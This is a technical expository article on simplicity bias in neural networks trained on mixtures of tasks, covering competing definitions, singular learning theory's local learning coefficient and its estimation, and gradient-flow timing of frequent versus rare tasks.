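# Simplicity bias in neural networks trained on a mixture of tasks

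## What simplicity bias means when the data mix many tasks

Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to favor simple solutions when more complex ones are also available. Researchers have reported it in many kinds of neural networks. They use it to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples still predict well on new data, and why a network sometimes learns a crude rule when a better one exists. The term is loose, especially when the training data come from many tasks.

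A neural network computes a function of its input, and a long list of numbers w, its parameters or weights, fixes which function that is. The loss L(w) measures how far the network's answers fall short of the right ones, averaged over examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, draws a small random batch of examples, works out which small change in the parameters would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change, and repeats. Suppose now that each example comes from one of several tasks, and that task k supplies a share πₖ of the examples, its task frequency. The loss of the mixture is then

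L(w) = Σₖ πₖ Lₖ(w), with Σₖ πₖ = 1,

where Lₖ is the average loss on task k alone. The gradient splits in the same way, so a task with 1% of the examples pulls on the parameters, on average, with 1% of its own gradient.

In a toy example of such a mixture, each input is a string of seven bits preceded by a flag that marks the task. On 99% of the examples, the task is to copy the first bit. On the other 1%, it is to compute the string's parity, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A network that assigns equal probability to both answers has a loss of one bit per example. Once it copies correctly but still guesses on parity, its average loss is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits, so learning to copy achieves 99% of the possible reduction in loss.

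Parity is hard to learn because it does not break down into lower-order correlations, an explanation that *Sometimes less is more* (2026) takes from earlier theory. A network that has found six of the seven relevant bits predicts no better than one that has found none. Parity is also rare in this mixture, so if the network learns it late, its rarity may explain the delay as much as its difficulty does.

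### Three claims under one name

Recent papers define simplicity bias differently, and the definitions are about different things: prior probability, order in time, and final choice.

A function's prior probability is the chance that a network computes it when the weights are drawn at random, before any training. The claim is that simple functions fill more of parameter space than complex ones, and so come up more often. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven bits to one, about 3 × 10³⁸, so if all were equally likely, even a sample of 10¹⁰ would be extremely unlikely to contain the same function twice. They drew up to 10¹⁰ sets of weights and found some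 functions many times, all of them highly compressible. The probabilities fitted a bound of the form P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Their estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, since a sample of 10¹⁰ can show only about ten.

A random network is much more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one, but there are vastly more complex functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) added up the probabilities of the functions at each level of complexity. For a network with ordinary initial weights, the total was nearly the same at every level, because the exponential fall in probability roughly cancelled the exponential growth in the number of functions.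 So such a network is not especially likely to compute a simple function.

As a claim about order in time, simplicity bias means that training finds simple solutions before complex ones. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) use the term this way in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. In the toy mixture, this claim predicts that the network learns copying before parity, but it doesn't cover what the randomly initialized network computes before training.

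*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines simplicity bias as favouring simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones are equally compatible with the data. Suppose the training set contains all 128 strings for copying but only 20 of them for parity. Then 2¹⁰⁸ functions fit the parity examples perfectly. One is parity itself, and another is a table that stores the 20 answers and returns 0 for every other string. Both have the same training loss, and the claim is that the network ends up with the simpler one.

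### One without the others

Mingard and colleagues found that a network can be biased toward simple functions before training and still learn one more complex than necessary. They increased the standard deviation of the initial weights in a ten-layer network from 1 to 8, which weakened the bias but did not remove it. At 8, they estimated, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. They then trained both versions to zero error on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. The version with a standard deviation of 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the other typically learned one more complex than the target, although simpler functions fitted the training data just as well. Complex functions were so numerous that they outweighed the 10²⁵ advantage of the simplest ones.

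How much of the starting bias survives also depends on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier from 25 different scales of initial weights. Plain SGD with a low learning rate (a small step size) fitted over 99.5% of the training labels at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter, the spread shrank to 4.3 percentage points, and with a well-tuned SGD recipe it vanished. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about simplicity, but these results show that what is true of random networks need not hold after training.

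A network can learn simpler tasks first even when only one final function fits the data. If the training set contains every string for both tasks, a network that learns copying before parity shows an order of learning, but no preference among functions that fit equally well. A network can also end with a simple function after first learning a more complex one. For example, it might store the twenty parity answers as a table and only later replace the table with the simpler general rule.

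*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) discusses a procedure called guess-and-check, which draws random weights, tests them on the training data, and repeats until a set fits. If a single draw produces the target function with probability p, the expected wait is 1/p draws. Simple targets have a large p, so they come up soon. The procedure learns nothing between draws, so any preference it has for simple functions comes entirely from the prior. Whether gradient descent finds similar solutions is a contested empirical question.

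### Where the idea came from

The early experiments that popularized the idea looked at the order in which networks learn. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, started from the fact that networks can fit completely random labels. They corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training examples in two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). When the corruption was in the labels, the network learned the general patterns before the exceptions. Its accuracy on held-out images peaked before it had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the noise.

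They also measured complexity by the share of images whose predicted class flips under a tiny change to the pixels. A high share means that the boundaries between the network's classes run densely through the data. The share rose during training on both clean and random data, and it rose sharply as the networks went from learning real patterns to fitting noise.

This evidence doesn't separate complexity from rarity, which matters a great deal for mixtures. A random label is complex, but it also occurs only once, while the stroke that makes a 7 recurs in thousands of images. *Position* (2026) raises the more general concern that the real bias may simply be towards patterns that occur disproportionately often.

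Two years later came Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, a paper that later work usually cites under the name of a co-author, Kalimeris. They compared a network, step by step, with a linear classifier, which sorts inputs by a weighted sum of their features. Equal accuracy would prove little, since two classifiers can both be right 75% of the time on quite different images. So they asked how much of the network's success the linear classifier accounts for. Write F for the network's predictions, C for the linear classifier's, Y for the true labels, and I for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Their measure is

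μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | C),

that is, what the network reveals about the labels, minus what it still reveals to someone who already has the linear classifier's answer. If μ equals I(F; Y), the network adds nothing to the linear classifier.

They divided μ by I(F; Y) at the step where the network first did as well as the linear classifier. For comparison, they computed the same ratio with a random stand-in for the linear classifier, which carries as much information about the labels but makes its mistakes at random.

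| Two-class task | Accuracy of the linear classifier | Share of the network's success it explains | Share the random stand-in explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | about 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | about 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes against last five | about 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic wave pattern in 100 dimensions | about 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

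After that step, μ plateaued until the network had fitted every training example. The network kept what the linear classifier got right as it learned more.

The rows are not equally strong evidence. On MNIST the stand-in already explains half. The third row shows the sharpest contrast but is the weakest evidence, because many linear classifiers do about equally well there, so Nakkiran and colleagues fitted theirs to imitate the network's own outputs. Also, a classifier that is right 58% of the time on two equally common classes provides only about 0.02 of the one bit in each label, if its mistakes fall evenly on both classes. The measure captures only agreement on the data, so the early network was not necessarily linear, and its boundary could be very jagged away from the data.

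Both papers studied networks trained on one task at a time. Applied to the toy mixture, the 2019 result suggests that early in training, the network should behave like the best linear rule, which returns the first bit regardless of the flag. That rule is right on 99.5% of all examples but no better than chance on the parity examples.

### Rival measures of "simple"

Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the comparison with small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers in place of the linear classifier, and found similar but blurrier phases. They conceded that the number of layers may be an imperfect gauge of simplicity and left the right one as an open question. It still is. At least five candidates are in use:

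- Compressed program length is the size of the shortest program that computes the function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues compressed the list of the function's 128 outputs instead.
- Description length counts the bits needed to state a solution and then the data with its help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use it to argue that a complex rule wins once there are enough data to repay its cost.
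- The number of hidden units, or the rank in a linear network, is the gauge that Zhang and colleagues use: the fewest neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads that can express the solution.
- The order of the input statistics is the highest level of correlation a classifier draws on: averages, then pairwise correlations, then correlations among three or more inputs.
- The learning coefficient describes how fast the volume of nearby parameters with almost equal loss shrinks as the tolerance shrinks.

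Whether parity counts as simple depends on the measure. A short program can compute it by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd. But odd and even seven-bit strings have identical statistics over any six or fewer bits, so parity is as complex as a seven-bit function can be when measured by the order of the statistics. A short program doesn't guarantee a high prior probability either. Flipping any one bit changes parity's output. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes that random networks tend to compute functions that hardly respond to large changes in the input, which makes some simple functions unlikely.

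Two measures of complexity can also give different results for the same training run. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a single artificial neuron to separate two classes of points. In the two dimensions that matter, each class fills a rectangle. A single neuron's boundary is always straight, so complexity did not increase when measured by the number of units or the shape of the function. But the direction of the boundary changed during training. At first it depended only on the difference between the class averages, then also on how the points of each class spread around their average, and finally on fourth-order statistics, which turned it towards the boundary that separates the classes perfectly. Measured by the order of the input statistics that influenced the neuron, complexity rose in stages.

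Large trained models pose the same difficulty. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) worked with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They gradually smoothed the units of one such model, which was meant to strengthen its simplicity bias. A score based on how much the output varies along a path between two images stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. Another score, the model's sensitivity to coarse image detail divided by its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. They favour this ratio, which they proposed, partly because it moves in the expected direction, but that argument assumes that the smoothing made the model simpler.

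## The Bayesian argument from the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. It measures complexity by the learning coefficient and gives a formula for how a Bayesian learner weighs complexity against accuracy. The formula implies that the learner favors a simple, rough solution until it has enough examples to justify a more complex, more accurate one. For a mixture of tasks, this gives a rough estimate of how many examples the learner needs before the accuracy gained by learning each task outweighs the added complexity.

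### Many settings, one function

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling every weight and bias that feeds into a ReLU unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Any other positive factor also works, so at least a whole curve of weight and bias settings produces each function.

Some functions can be implemented by far more parameter settings than others. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. A solution that needs only three of a hundred hidden units therefore leaves many more weights free to vary than one that needs all hundred. This is the intuition for treating such freedom as a sign of simplicity.

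Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a detectable effect (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). All other models are singular. The classical formulas for complexity assume a regular model, in which every solution is equally complex to leading order.

### Measuring the volume around a solution

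Suppose that training has reached a local minimum w*, a point where no small change of the parameters lowers the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the exponent λ that governs how fast:

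V(ε) ∝ ε^λ as ε → 0.

The full law also has a factor (−log ε)^(m−1), where m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with the two examples below, and m = 1 in both.

The first example is the loss L = w₁² + w₂², whose graph is a round bowl. The points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so λ = 1.

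The loss L = w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its minima form a cross. Within the square where w₁ and w₂ run from −1 to 1, the loss is below ε wherever |w₁| < √ε / w₂². Integrating over w₂ shows that this region has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

The difference is large even at moderate tolerances. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the region around the cross has an area of 0.76, about a fifth of the square. Halving a small ε halves the area of the disc but removes only about 16% of the area around the cross, because (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84. To halve the area around the cross, ε must be sixteen times smaller.

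Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information. Singling out a region that fills half of a space takes one bit, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small permitted error is halved. λ is one bit for the bowl and a quarter of a bit for the cross.

In a regular model with d parameters, every minimum is bowl-shaped and λ is d/2. Making the bowl steeper changes the constant in front of ε^λ but not the exponent. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2, can differ between minima, and depends on both the data and the network. Adding parameters can lower it. Lau and colleagues plotted the exact coefficients of many randomly generated deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another, and found that the coefficients fell as the networks got deeper.

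### Why the simple solution wins early

A Bayesian learner doesn't commit itself to one setting of the parameters. It begins with a prior φ(w), which spreads weight over all settings, and multiplies the weight of each w by the probability that w assigns to the n training examples. If Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples, measured in natural logarithms, that probability is exp(−nLₙ(w)). The total weight of a region of parameters is then

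Z = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

and its free energy is F = −log Z. The learner puts most of its weight on the region with the lowest free energy.

A rough calculation shows how volume enters. Parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than 1/n keep at least a fraction 1/e of the weight density at w*. Those whose loss is much higher hardly count. So Z is roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

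F ≈ n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n.

Watanabe's theorem makes this precise. It adds a term −(m−1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

Suppose now that a simple solution A competes with a more accurate but more complex solution B. Write ΔL for the amount by which B's loss is lower and Δλ for the amount by which its LLC is higher. The log-odds of B against A are the difference between their free energies:

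log(Z_B / Z_A) ≈ n ΔL − Δλ log n.

B's advantage grows in proportion to n, while its handicap grows only as log n. While n is small the handicap can dominate, and the learner prefers A even though A fits worse. Eventually B must win, however complex it is. The crossover comes where n / log n = Δλ / ΔL. (The equation also has a root just above n = 1, which means nothing, because the formula holds only for large n.)

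Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, explain the same reversal in terms of message length. Describing a complex solution adds to the message once, but using that solution slightly shortens the encoding of each example, so the total message is shorter only if there are enough examples. The reversal does not occur in a regular model, where Δλ is always zero and the more accurate solution is favored from the start, ignoring terms that do not grow with n.

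This argument applies to Bayesian learners that see n examples, and it may not carry over to gradient descent. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use a trade-off of this form in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* to explain why some networks learn a general solution and later lose it.

### When a task in a mixture pays for itself

The formula extends to a mixture of tasks in a simple way. What follows is an illustration with invented values, not a measurement. A network could learn one more task, which supplies a share π of the examples. Learning it would cut the loss on that task by δ, and so the loss of the whole mixture by πδ, and would raise the LLC by Δλ. The Bayesian learner prefers to include the task when

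n π δ > Δλ log n.

The table gives the crossover for δ = 0.5.

| Task frequency π | Added complexity Δλ | Crossover n | Examples of the task by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 215 | 108 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 497 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 497 | 249 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 19,800 | 198 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1,460 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1,460 | 730 |

Making a task fifty times rarer, from π = 0.5 to π = 0.01, delays the crossover by a factor of 92. The delay is more than proportional because the penalty Δλ log n grows with n. The rare task therefore needs 198 of its own examples to reach its crossover, while the frequent task needs only 108, although both are equally complex.

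The preference also changes abruptly. For the task with π = 0.5 and Δλ = 10, the odds are about 20 to 1 against including it at n = 200 and slightly better than 20 to 1 in favor at n = 230.

The crossover depends only on the ratio Δλ / (πδ), so halving a task's frequency has the same effect as doubling its complexity. A learner can take up a simple task that makes up 1% of the examples at the same point as a task fifty times as complex that makes up half of them. On this theory, we therefore cannot tell whether a task is complex or rare just from when a learner takes it up.

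In the previous section's mixture of copying and parity, a network that guesses on either task has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats on that task. If the two tasks were equally complex for the network, each adding 10 to the LLC, the reduction in loss from learning copying, which makes up 99% of the examples, would outweigh the added complexity from about n = 60. For parity, which makes up 1%, this would happen only from about n = 13,750. Parity would need more than 200 times as many examples solely because it is rarer in the mixture.

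These numbers rest on several assumptions, including that the total complexity is the sum of the tasks' individual complexities. If two tasks can use some of the same computation, the one learned later adds less complexity than it would alone, and if a small network has too few units for both, the later task may add more.

The calculation also assumes that the lower-order terms cancel, including the multiplicities and the weight that the prior gives to each region. If the constant term were 10 units higher for the more complex solution, the crossover would move from 215 to about 263 at π = 0.5, and from 19,800 to about 22,000 at π = 0.01. The difference may be much larger. The 10²⁵ advantage that Mingard and colleagues estimated for the simplest functions corresponds to 58 units of free energy.

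Also, the formula describes what happens when n is large, and no theorem guarantees that 215 examples, or even 19,800, are enough for it to be accurate for a network with a million parameters. The theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently and that all parameter settings with the lowest loss make the same predictions. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the second assumption is for real data. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe theoretical weakness for text. They partly address it by counting each full stretch of training text as one example. This makes sense for the pretraining loss, but it leaves out anything a language model gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

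### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

The formula is of little practical use unless someone can measure λ. An exact calculation requires advanced algebraic geometry and is out of reach for almost all neural networks. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate it by shaking the trained network gently and recording how much its loss rises. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
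2. Draw a random batch of examples and record the loss on it.
3. Take a small step that combines three influences: the gradient, which pulls towards lower loss; a spring of strength γ, which pulls back towards w*; and random noise.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, and discard the early ones, in which the loss is still climbing.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

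With step size η, the update in step 3 is

w ← w + (η/2) [−nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise of variance η.

This sampling method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If it works as intended, it visits each w near w* with a frequency proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampler favors weights with low loss. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n.

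The volume law lets us calculate λ from the rise in loss. If V(ε) ∝ ε^λ and the sampler gives a point with excess loss ε a weight of exp(−nβε), then the average excess is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. The average excess is 1/(nβ) for the bowl and a quarter of that for the cross, because the cross has a wider region of low loss and the same disturbance therefore raises the loss less.

Watanabe proved that the estimate is right on average as n grows, as long as the sampling is exact and stays within a small neighborhood of the minimum. The practical method meets neither condition exactly. The spring makes the sampler less likely to leave the neighborhood but doesn't prevent it. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the spring leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable values of γ, but haven't proved it.

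Deep linear networks can be used to check the method because Miki Aoyagi has derived their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes, from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters, with between 54 and 100 successful runs at each size. The estimates tracked the exact values across the whole range, both at weights known to be optimal and at weights that SGD had found, as in practice.

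This is good evidence that the estimator can work at scale, but deep linear networks are an unusually easy case because they compute only linear functions, however large they are. Lau and colleagues also chose the sampler's step size and chain length separately for each range of network sizes, and some runs failed because the sampler became unstable.

They then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier whose true LLC is unknown, on CIFAR-10. In separate experiments they varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and the momentum from 0 to 0.9 (momentum carries part of each step over into the next). They ran each configuration with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC and higher accuracy on new images. Training loss could not have been used to distinguish the networks, because it fell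 to nearly zero in most runs.

That pattern fits the idea that these training choices push a network towards simpler solutions. But it is a correlation across training recipes, so it doesn't establish that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy. It also isn't evidence about the order in which a network learns different tasks.

The estimates were far below half the parameter count, which is the learning coefficient of a regular model. For a network with 1.86 million parameters trained on handwritten digits, they were about 1,000 rather than 930,000. It is unclear how literally to take such an estimate.

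### What the sampler's settings do to the estimate

In theory, the choice of γ and β should not affect the answer. In practice it does, and a short calculation shows why. Consider a single direction in which the loss rises as (h/2)u², where u is the distance from w* and h is the curvature. The exact contribution of this direction to λ is 1/2, however gentle the slope. With the spring in place, the estimator instead gives

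½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

A direction contributes almost its full 1/2 to the estimated learning coefficient if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is well below that, because the quadratic penalty of strength γ then restricts the sampler more than the loss does.

In a mixture, this can make the estimated LLC understate the complexity of rare tasks. If only one task depends on a certain direction, the curvature of the mixture's loss in that direction is the task's own curvature times π. Suppose the curvature on the task's own examples is 100, with γ = 300 and nβ = 30, the values Urdshals and colleagues used for language models. The direction then adds 0.42 to the estimate if the task makes up half of the mixture, but only 0.05 if it makes up 1%. The exact contribution is 0.5 in both cases.

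*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data long before it generalizes. The paper also tests the sampler's settings by changing them while keeping the trained network fixed. The final estimate varied log-linearly with γ at several step sizes. The paper concludes that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult, and that estimates are comparable with each other only under identical settings.

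Published work doesn't use one standard set of sampler settings, even within a single paper. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size ranges from 0.00001 to 0.003 between experiments, γ is either 1 or 5, and the number of steps is between 400 and 2,000. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a more systematic procedure for a related measurement. The procedure sweeps over step size, nβ and γ at several points in training to find settings that keep the sampler stable at all of them. Stability makes the estimates repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

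The theory behind the sampler is also incomplete. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails for networks with two or more layers. They compared five samplers on deep linear networks with known LLCs and up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients did best. The samplers recovered real information about the shape of the loss near a minimum, but Hitchcock and Hoogland say that existing theory does not explain why.

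Urdshals and colleagues found that the recommended β was too small for stable estimates in their language models. With other settings, they got estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they list these values as unrealistic. They therefore compare only different training stages of the same model, under fixed settings, hypothesizing that any distortion affects all the stages alike.

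That is a sensible precaution, but the hypothesis can fail. If the curvature of the loss in some direction grows past γ/(nβ) during training, the LLC estimate rises even though the exact coefficient stays the same. A rising LLC estimate therefore suggests growing complexity but does not establish it on its own.

### Networks that have not finished learning

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum of the loss. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the estimator makes sense near any local minimum, not only the best one. For simplicity bias, however, the interesting moments come in the middle of training, when a network has learned some tasks but not others. The loss can often still fall at that stage. A network that copies correctly but guesses on parity may be at a saddle or on a gentle slope rather than at a local minimum.

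The estimator can then give meaningless results. If the sampler drifts to weights with a lower loss than it started from, the average rise in loss is negative, and so is the estimated complexity. Lau and colleagues recommend smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger spring, but warn that each remedy has drawbacks. For example, short runs explore too little, and a strong spring outweighs the loss, which the method is meant to measure. In their ResNet18 experiments, they removed the rare negative and divergent estimates by hand.

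Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give a theoretical reason why estimates can still be meaningful in unfinished networks. They study models of sequences, such as text. For sequences of two words, the data amount to a table of the probability of every pair. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of patterns, each linking a weighted group of first words to a weighted group of second words. Chen and Murfet call these patterns modes and extend the idea to longer sequences. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified version of the data, which they call the effective distribution.

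They prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain threshold, under assumptions about how little the network's gradients respond to weak modes. The sampler therefore measures the geometry of the loss on the effective distribution. A network may well be at a minimum of that loss even though its loss on the full data could still fall. The inverse temperature sets the resolution, so changing it can include more or less of the fine structure in the measurement.

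Suppose a task in the mixture shows up in the data only through weak modes, and the network hasn't learned it yet. If this account is right, an LLC estimate taken at that stage can be a fair measure of the complexity of what the network has already learned. For the same reason, the estimate contains little information about the missing task, and it may continue to omit that task after the network has begun to learn it.

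### Is a solution with a low coefficient simple?

The Bayesian argument shows that learning from few examples favors solutions with a low λ, but it doesn't establish whether those solutions are simple in any other sense.

One such sense is description length. In a scheme by Urdshals and colleagues, the network's architecture determines the code for solutions. A solution that fills more of parameter space gets a shorter code because its weights need less precision. The solution needs to be specified only to within an error of about 1/n, since n examples can't distinguish anything finer. They prove that a code of this kind exists whose total length is about λ log n more than the length achieved by someone who already knows the true distribution. The proof assumes that the network can represent that distribution exactly.

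This is the same λ log n as in the free energy, so two of the rival measures of simplicity coincide to leading order. This match also connects the Bayesian argument with Marty and colleagues' argument from description length.

Urdshals and colleagues then tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with many published checkpoints from training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A model that needs fewer values is easier to compress. In each model, the number of values needed rose with the estimated LLC over a long stretch of training. A straight line fitted this stretch with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), though the fits left out some checkpoints.

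The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the LLC rose smoothly throughout training in most of these models, and anything else that rose smoothly would have correlated with it. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. Other methods of compression gave a rougher match. When they replaced weight matrices with smaller factors, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but in the largest model it levelled off late in training while the LLC kept rising. Random noise gave the expected result when its size was proportional to each weight, but a more complicated one when its size was the same for all weights.

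The predicted and measured magnitudes don't match. The approximate formula gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. With λ in the hundreds, d at a billion and ε at 0.5, that is less than a millionth of a bit per weight, far less than any rounding scheme achieves. So the experiment supports the claim that models with a higher estimated LLC are harder to compress, but it does not confirm the estimated values.

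With program length, the agreement can break down altogether. Lau and colleagues give an example to show this, partly in reply to a criticism by Joar Skalse. Explaining simplicity bias by a preference for low λ is circular, Skalse objected, if "simple" just means whatever the network prefers. Their example is a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

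Here f₁ is a function with a short program, such as the one that returns its input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where the loss rises as the square of the distance and λ = 1/2. It computes f₂ at w = 0, where the loss rises only as the sixteenth power and λ = 1/16. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1, then at a tolerance of 0.0001 the model matches the lookup table on about 56% of the interval and the short program on about 0.1%, so a Bayesian learner with this model would favor the table.

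Lau and colleagues accept that the circularity objection holds for the LLC taken alone, since it measures how complex a solution is for one particular model, but they consider their example contrived. They suggest that the parameters of a real network resemble a program's source code more than a dial that blends two ready-made functions, so a low λ might still correspond to a short program. They present this as an intuition and leave the proof to future work.

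## Why gradient descent learns some parts of a mixture before others

Unlike the Bayesian learner of the previous section, which compares whole regions of parameters, gradient descent takes small steps from the initial weights. It first learns whatever lowers the loss fastest from there. In a simple enough network, we can calculate exactly when it will learn each task.

### Two tasks with separate weights

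Suppose each input has two coordinates, one for each task. An example of either task has a random number x in that task's coordinate and zero in the other, and the average of x² is 1. The right answer is sx, where s is the strength of the target. The network is linear and has one hidden unit per task, so it multiplies x by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its answer is px, where p = ab, and it has learned the task once p reaches s.

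With half the squared error as the loss, a task of frequency π adds π(s − p)²/2 to the loss of the mixture. If the learning rate is very small, gradient descent follows a smooth path called gradient flow, on which each weight moves at a rate equal to its negative gradient:

da/dt = πb(s − p) and db/dt = πa(s − p).

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. By the product rule, p grows at the rate π(a² + b²)(s − p). Weights that start equal stay equal, so a² + b² = 2p, and

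dp/dt = 2πp(s − p).

Integrating from the starting value p₀ gives

t = [ln(p/(s − p)) + ln((s − p₀)/p₀)] / (2πs).

Halfway, at p = s/2, the first logarithm is zero. The time to half-learning is therefore

ln((s − p₀)/p₀) / (2πs).

For p₀ = 0.001 and s = 1, a task with frequency 0.9 reaches this point at t = 3.8, and a task with frequency 0.1 reaches it at t = 34.5. The table shows the progress of both tasks through training.

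| Time t | p for the frequent task | p for the rare task | Loss of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.573 | 0.002 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.288 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.003 |

Between t = 10 and t = 20 the loss hardly changes, although the network still gets every example of the rare task wrong. This happens because learning depends on the product of two weights, a and b. The gradient of each weight is proportional to the other, so while both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, but raising both weights together would lower the loss, so that point is a saddle. Near it p grows exponentially, but it starts so small that the growth is barely visible for a long time and then looks like a sudden jump. Smaller starting weights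 delay the jump but hardly change how long it lasts. With p₀ = 0.000001, half-learning takes 7.7 and 69 units of time, while the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.4 and 22 units, almost the same as before.

A network with one weight p per task has no such plateau. Its equation is dp/dt = π(s − p), and p reaches half its final value at time ln 2/π, which is 0.8 units for the frequent task and 6.9 for the rare one. The network still learns the frequent task nine times faster, but the strength of the target, s, no longer affects the timing. In the two-layer network, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 at a frequency of 0.9 delays half-learning from 3.8 to 25.5 units.

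Here each task needs one hidden unit, so the two are equally complex, and the network learns the rare task later only because it is rare. The Bayesian calculation confounded rarity with complexity, and it also gives a different delay. Under gradient flow, a task that is nine times rarer takes nine times as long to learn, so it needs the same number of its own examples as the frequent task. In the Bayesian calculation, the rarer task needed more of its own examples too.

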